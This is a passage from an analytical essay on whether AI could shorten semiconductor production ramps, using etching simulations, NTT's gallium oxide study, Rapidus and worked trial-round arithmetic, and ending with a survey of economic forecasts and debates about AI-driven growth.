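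A random recipe had about a 0.003% chance of meeting the targets. The best of three senior engineers met them for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in batches of four, the engineers' average batch size. Three junior engineers, with less than a year's experience, spent about twice as much as the seniors to make the same progress.

The software started with 32 random recipes and then chose one at a time. Each version ran 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues let one losing run continue, and it took $739,000 to reach the target. The rules put the software at some disadvantage. Each recipe it chose cost $2,000, while the engineers paid $1,250 per recipe in batches of four, and it couldn't use the pictures. But Kanarik and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the fact that the software had no knowledge of etching built in, so it spent money exploring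 regions that an engineer would have avoided.

They then had the best engineer start the job and the software finish it. The engineer also told the software which range of each setting to search. Within those ranges, a random recipe had about a 0.27% chance of success, 90 times as high as before. By the counting limit, that advice supplied about 6.5 bits of information. With the best software version and handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000, half of what the engineer had spent alone.

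The timing of the handover from engineer to software mattered. After the earliest handover tested, most runs still cost more than the engineer working alone, and by the time of a late handover, the engineer had already spent too much. The engineer made fast progress at first but then struggled to meet all six targets at once. In 95% of their recipes, the engineers changed only one or two settings, which makes a result easy to interpret but is a slow way to find a combination that meets all the targets. The software changed many settings together, without any explanation for the choices.

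This was a single task in a simulator with almost no accidental variation. The 13 wins in 300 came from software without prior knowledge, so they reveal little about what an AI system could do today. A language model trained on the plasma etching literature could propose sensible ranges and first recipes, which is most of what the engineer contributed. Kanarik and colleagues expected that building such knowledge into the software would allow an earlier handover, but that the software would need new data close to the target, where the settings interact in complicated ways. GPT-5's work on proteins shows that a language model can direct a long series of experiments, but that search used 36,000 trials, so it is poor evidence of how the model would perform with a hundred.

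### Gallium oxide

In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* (August 2026), Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues at the Japanese telecoms company NTT reported using Bayesian optimisation on real equipment. They wanted better films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor that could be useful in power electronics. They made the films by sputtering, in which a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material and the atoms settle on a wafer. Sputtering is cheap and common in industry, but gallium oxide films made this way are usually poor crystals.

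The software controlled the temperature, the power, and the flows of argon and oxygen. After each run, an optical instrument shone light through the film, and a program calculated the film's Urbach energy, a measure of disorder in the material for which lower values are better. The software used the result to choose the next recipe, then started the next run. People still loaded the wafers, up to five at a time, and carried the finished films to the optical instrument.

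For the first seven runs, the researchers varied only the temperature. The software chose the settings for the next 59. The best film came on run 56, with an Urbach energy of 182 millielectronvolts (meV). The previous best for a sputtered film was 280, although some more elaborate methods have reached 150. Repeating the recipe gave 184, so accidental variation was small compared with the improvement. The researchers could therefore learn a lot from single runs, unlike engineers looking for a 3-point gain in chip yield. The recipe also worked without further tuning on a different kind of wafer, made of gallium oxide itself.

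Bayesian optimisation normally gives its user a good recipe but no explanation of why it works. Wakabayashi and colleagues therefore trained a second model on all 66 runs to see how each setting affected the result. The effects were mostly additive, and the only notable exception was that the best oxygen flow depended on the temperature. From this they drew a rule that a person can follow: tune the temperature, power, argon and oxygen in turn, then adjust temperature and oxygen together.

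If the effects of the settings are additive, an engineer can tune each setting separately. With four settings of ten values each, this takes only about 40 trials, rather than the 10,000 needed to test every combination. No one can safely assume beforehand that the effects are additive, because this method would fail if every setting interacted with every other.

A person then tested the rule without the software. After 58 runs the best film was at 183 meV, almost as good as the software's best. It took 65 runs to reach 182 meV, and after 85 the person had a film at 163 meV, clearly better than anything the software had made. The software had stopped after 66 runs, so it isn't clear whether it would also have reached 163 meV with more.

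The software needed only slightly fewer runs than the person, 56 against 65, but the difference in working days was much larger. The automated equipment managed seven or eight runs a day and reached 182 meV in about 8 working days. A person doing about three runs a day by hand would need about 22 working days for 65 runs. Wakabayashi and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to automation. They add that the comparison favors the person, who was following a rule drawn from the machine's data, and that unguided trial and error would probably have taken much longer.

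The rule rests on a fairly weak model, so the person's success is better evidence for it than the model's fit. The model explained only about 43% of the variation in runs left out of its training. When it was trained on 215 runs, including the person's and 63 extra ones spread across the untested recipes, it explained 65%. The overall pattern stayed the same, but the interaction between temperature and oxygen looked stronger.

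Before the study, the rule was an undiscovered fact, and finding it required making dozens of films. It can now be stated in one sentence, which an AI system can read and another laboratory with similar equipment can use as a starting point. NTT's trials may therefore save other people some of theirs.

### More data from every wafer

Rapidus, a chipmaker founded in 2022, is relying on richer measurement throughout its factory. It is preparing to make 2-nanometre chips on the island of Hokkaido, using a process derived from IBM's. Other chipmakers run some steps on many wafers at once, but Rapidus handles each wafer individually throughout the main part of the process. It feeds the data from each one into AI models, which it says will help yields rise faster. In its announcement of the first prototypes, Rapidus (2025) said that engineers can try an adjustment on a single wafer, inspect it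 and, if the adjustment worked, apply it to all later wafers.

Whether one wafer is enough depends on what the engineers measure. If yields vary by 10 points from wafer to wafer, engineers can reliably detect only a gain of at least about 28 points from a single wafer, even when they know the normal yield exactly. Film thickness or line width may vary much less, in which case one wafer could be enough. To detect small gains in yield, the company would have to combine data from hundreds of wafers. Its system could help with that too, because wafers treated slightly differently can serve as a continuous trial, much like evolutionary operation.

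According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, collecting the extra data requires more complex and costly equipment, reduces the number of wafers some machines process per hour, and could lengthen the time wafers take to get through the line. Rapidus, however, promises a cycle time of 50 days, compared with a typical 120, according to van Gerven (2025) in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*.

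There is little evidence so far on whether the approach works. Rapidus's first prototype transistors had the expected electrical properties in July 2025, but a year later the company still hadn't published a yield. Japan's economy ministry (METI) expects Rapidus to meet a target for defect density in the 2026 fiscal year, but its plan, *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), doesn't give the number. In December 2026 Rapidus postponed volume production of some of its most advanced chips to the year ending March 2029 or later, but kept to the year ending March 2028 for others. It blamed customers' rising technical demands, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网科技 in *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026).

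There may be a technical reason as well. Two weeks earlier, Shilov (2026) wrote in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that Rapidus can make working transistors but reportedly finds it much harder to combine them into working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. This could slow its learning too, because memory is one of the most informative things a fab can test. If a few cells in a large array fail, engineers can tell from their addresses exactly where to look, but if the whole array fails, they may learn little more than they would from a pass/fail trial.

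## How much of a ramp greater intelligence could save

There is a fairly simple argument that no intelligence, however great, could shorten a production ramp by much. It has four premises:

1. A new process depends on undiscovered facts.
2. Those facts come only from trials.
3. Each trial takes a minimum time, and some trials have to wait for the results of others.
4. No other route to the product avoids the trials.

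Together the premises rule out an instant ramp, but they don't show how long the shortest possible ramp would be. If a ramp now takes two years and the only unavoidable part is a 90-day trial, a great enough intelligence could save 88% of the time without contradicting any premise. The argument therefore requires an estimate of how much of today's ramps is unavoidable, and every premise is open to objections that lower that estimate.

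### Processes that are mostly old

Hardly any process is entirely new. At the chipmakers Appleyard and colleagues described, about half the steps in a new process were typically new, and Multiplex Electronics aimed for no more than 30%. Engineers already know a lot about the old steps and can compute some facts about the new ones. When TSMC copied a whole process to Arizona, yields there were good early on.

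But an old step may behave differently when it comes before or after a new one. A process with 100 steps has 4,950 pairs of steps. If 30 steps are new, 51% of the pairs include at least one new step. With 50 new steps the share is 75%, and with 90, the proportion Supreme Technologies attempted, it is 99%. Most pairs probably don't affect each other, and a good engineer can guess which ones might. Still, a company that reuses 70% of its steps shouldn't expect to avoid 70% of the unexpected problems.

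### Fewer rounds

A fact counts as undiscovered only if nobody could find or compute it without a trial, so it is hard to deny that discovering one takes trials. But this definition doesn't settle how many trials are needed.

Suppose a ramp needs five rounds of trials, one after another. In each round the wafers take 90 days to process, and the engineers take 14 days to analyse the results and plan the next round. With R rounds, P days of processing and A days of analysis, the ramp takes

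R × (P + A) = 5 × (90 + 14) = 520 days

An AI system could speed up the analysis, reduce the number of rounds, or do both.

| | Days | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Five rounds, 14 days of analysis each | 520 | |
| Five rounds, analysis ten times as fast | 457 | 12% |
| Five rounds, instant analysis | 450 | 13% |
| Three rounds, 14 days of analysis each | 312 | 40% |
| Three rounds, instant analysis | 270 | 48% |

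Analysis at ten times human speed saves 12% of the ramp, and infinitely fast analysis saves only 13%. Most of the 48% saving comes from running two fewer rounds. Human engineers who needed only three rounds would finish more than four months before an AI system that thought instantly but needed five.

Nobody seems to have tested in a chip factory whether greater intelligence could cut five rounds to three. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from the etching game that Kanarik and colleagues ran, which simulated a single step. In that game, an engineer and software together reached the target for half of what the engineer had spent alone.

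*Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to work out the law behind a controlled system with three variables by choosing what to measure. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 found the true law in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions across the critical range. The difficulty was getting it to measure there. If the early measurements missed a narrow peak, smooth curves fitted the data well and agreed with one another across the unmeasured gap, and the usual preference for simple equations counted against adding a peak. The paper recommends spreading the early experiments widely, then concentrating on whatever looks odd.

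In a factory, that would mean a broad first round and one or two narrower ones, which is about what the three-round ramp needs. But a system with three variables is tiny compared with a recipe that has dozens of settings, as some do. For a recipe like that, even a very broad first round would leave most combinations unmeasured.

### Trading wafers for time

Engineers can also run trials in parallel instead of in sequence, if they are willing to use more wafers. Suppose they choose among four options in each of the five rounds and try each option on a batch of 24 wafers. The best option in one round depends on what they chose in the round before. Running the rounds one at a time takes 20 batches. To merge two rounds into one, they have to try every option from the second round with every option from the first, which takes 16 batches instead of eight.

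| Rounds | Days, with instant analysis | Batches | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | 20 | 480 |
| 3 | 270 | 36 | 864 |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 1,920 |
| 1 | 90 | 1,024 | 24,576 |

Going from five rounds to three saves 180 days and uses 384 extra wafers, which looks worthwhile when a percentage point of yield is worth millions of dollars a month. Doing everything in one round would use about four months of Rapidus's planned initial output.

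Know-how and calculation can save a lot of time here. If an AI system could reliably narrow each choice from four options to two, the engineers could test every combination of all five choices in 32 batches, or 768 wafers. They would finish in one 90-day round and use fewer wafers than the three-round plan above. They would need even fewer if the effects of the choices simply added up, as they mostly did for gallium oxide.

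However, engineers cannot test a remedy in advance for a fault that nobody has noticed or predicted, and large losses can hide smaller ones. Some rounds of trials will therefore probably have to wait for others, however many wafers the company is willing to use.

The 90 days are not entirely a physical minimum either, since a fab can move trial batches to the front of every queue. Engineers can also stop some trials early. If they could judge the result of each of the five rounds after 20 days, and then ran one full trial to check the final recipe, the ramp would take

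5 × 20 + 90 = 190 days

with instant analysis, a saving of 63%. With 14 days of analysis after every trial, it would take 274 days. Instant analysis therefore saves 31% of this ramp, compared with 13% of the original one. The shorter the trials get, the more fast thinking is worth. The weak point is the early measurement, because a film that looks fine after 20 days may still ruin a later step.

### Choosing a product that existing processes can make

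A company that doesn't want to wait for a new process can sometimes design its product for an old one. Suppose a chip would measure 1 cm² on a new process but 2 cm² on an old process with 0.1 defects per cm². By the simple yield formula, 82% of the larger chips work. The new process fits twice as many chips on each wafer, so it produces more working chips only once its yield passes 41%. The larger chips may be slower or use more power, though, and some customers won't accept that.

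The same choice exists outside chipmaking. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, mention a minimal solar power system that the physicist Damon Binder designed for an economy with plenty of robot labour. Binder calculates that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. A designer who only wants energy can choose simple parts and accept lower efficiency, avoiding many of the unknowns in a more advanced design.

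Denain and Ho, who write for the research group Epoch AI, say this is the only public example they can think of that works through a specific technology with explicit assumptions about future AI. They complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. That seems right, and it means nobody can say in general whether a product could be made without new trials.

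A familiar design can also contain unknowns, as Fogbank did even though the agency that needed it had made it before. Binder's system has not been built, so it may contain unknowns too.

### A guess from inside a chip factory

An engineer who builds AI systems for one of Samsung's chip factories in the United States estimates that even if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, growth in the world's chip output would rise only from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1% over the next two or three years. Growth in output of the most advanced chips would rise from 14% to between 16.8% and 18.2%.

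These are small changes. After three years at 9.1%, the world would be making about 6% more chips than at 7%.

The engineer expects AI to find defects and their causes much faster, but not to remove the need to run wafers. A change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is running a thousand wafers a day. New fabs also need EUV machines from ASML, which arrive 12 to 18 months after a company orders them. The engineer thinks robots would add little because the machines in an advanced fab already do almost everything except repairs.

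The engineer calls the estimate a guess. Both ranges are the current growth rates multiplied by 1.2 and 1.3, and no calculation leads to those multipliers. The engineer also puts ASML's output of EUV machines at about 65 a quarter in some places and 65 a year in others. This discrepancy matters because the engineer would change their mind if ASML reached 200 a year, and 65 a quarter is already 260 a year.

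It is also hard to draw conclusions about ramps from these figures, because growth in chip output depends heavily on construction and the supply of machines. It could stay slow even if every ramp became much shorter. The engineer is surely right that fabs will still have to run wafers, but an AI system could make a big difference by eliminating only some of the physical trials. In the 520-day example, eliminating two of the five rounds would be enough.

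### The industrial explosion

Other forecasters expect far faster growth from an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots, so the number of workers no longer limits production. According to AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, the physical output of a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, instead of every few decades. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with Binder, gives about the same figure, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

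Both estimates use input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. In a much simplified, invented version, suppose it costs $1.44 to build the machines and buildings that produce $1 of output a year. If labour is free and all the output goes into building more of the same, the stock grows at a rate of

1 / 1.44 = 69% a year

and with continuous compounding it doubles in one year.

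The tables describe industries that already exist, so a forecast based on them mostly estimates how fast an economy could copy what it already knows how to make. Copying requires discovering few new facts. The economy could therefore double every year even if new processes had long ramps. At that rate, the rest of the economy would grow about 2.7-fold using older designs while one company spent 520 days on a ramp.

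The bigger difficulty is getting started. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot output can't grow much above the current trend until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply, but high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, accurate movement, limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, or about 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise over the next few years as suppliers respond. Reducer factories already exist, so expanding them should depend more on machines and know-how than on new discoveries.

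One researcher who works on such growth forecasts guesses that a superintelligence would learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each unit produced. This would be a one-off gain, after which costs would keep falling along the usual learning curve. On the car plant's curve, the gain would halve the defects per car at any given cumulative output, and the plant would reach 20 defects per car after building a tenth as many cars.

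Better planning alone cannot make some trials ten times as informative. In the earlier example of three culprits among 100 changes, an engineer who tests one change at a time needs about 76 pass/fail trials on average. Even a perfect plan would need about 18, making each trial only about four times as informative. To reach tenfold, the superintelligence would have to measure more than pass or fail, or work out some answers without a trial.

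### What becomes scarce

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between these forecasts. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* borrows from economics the idea that adding more of one input helps less when another is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much a task would benefit from more intelligence and what else limits the task.

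The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world and the need for data. He accepts that experiments often have to be done in sequence, so some projects may take a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can shorten. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing a faster experiment to replace a slower one.

Amodei thinks more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. Many of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things. He argues that they depend on skill, since the same few people tend to make them and some came long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also thinks most such discoveries are independent of one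 another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

That last point applies less well to a production ramp, because a wafer has to go through every step in order and one fault can hide another. His emphasis on measurement is more relevant. A new instrument that could predict after 20 days how good a finished chip will be would shorten every later trial, and a cleverer engineer might help a lot in inventing one.

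In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown with AI, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages.

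Their survey fits the third premise, since ideas pile up if people think of them faster than they can test them. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Scientific American's coverage of the study, also reports that AI is not helping as much in the laboratory. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Google economist Codreanu says that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do very well.

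A longer list of ideas can still be useful if someone chooses well which ones to test. If AI proposes ten times as many hypotheses and a laboratory tests only the most promising tenth, the laboratory runs as many experiments as before but should learn more from them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that when reasoning is plentiful, the problem is deciding which candidates deserve an experiment. Human experts still made that decision with Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes and ranks ideas in biomedicine.

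The survey also covers science in general, and the answers are scientists' own impressions. Testing is less of a problem in some fields than in chipmaking, where engineers have to wait for a wafer. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts the fastest early progress in formal subjects such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a program can check a proof.

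### Normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations take up AI much more slowly than researchers improve it. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes in its critical reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they estimate that the delay is decades long where mistakes are dangerous. One reason is that testing can't anticipate every condition a complicated model will meet. They give the example of a tool that the software company Epic developed to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

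The sepsis tool failed much as a laboratory recipe fails in a factory with worse furnaces. A company that lets AI choose its trials may have the same problem, and will want to check the system's advice before relying on it. But decades seems too long an estimate for chipmakers, because a bad suggestion in a trial ruins some wafers rather than killing a patient, and they learn within months whether a suggestion worked.

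Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the framework but allows that something like recursive self-improvement could break the pattern. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about how likely this is to happen soon when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought them together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an explosive improvement in AI software over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

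The scenario they discussed starts with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data, so it could begin without any new factories. It would then test the four premises, because extremely capable AI systems would have to use factories that people had built. Today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn something new. Kokotajlo thinks this weakness would largely disappear as AI research sped up, which would matter a great deal for ramps. An AI system that learned quickly from a few examples might need fewer rounds of trials, at least where there was something to learn from the wafers.

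Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. He expects AI in 2027 to control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Such robots could load wafers and carry finished films to an instrument, jobs that people still did in NTT's gallium oxide experiments. A laboratory could then run trials overnight, which helps most when each trial takes hours. The robots would do little to speed up a 90-day trial in a fab where machines already move the wafers.
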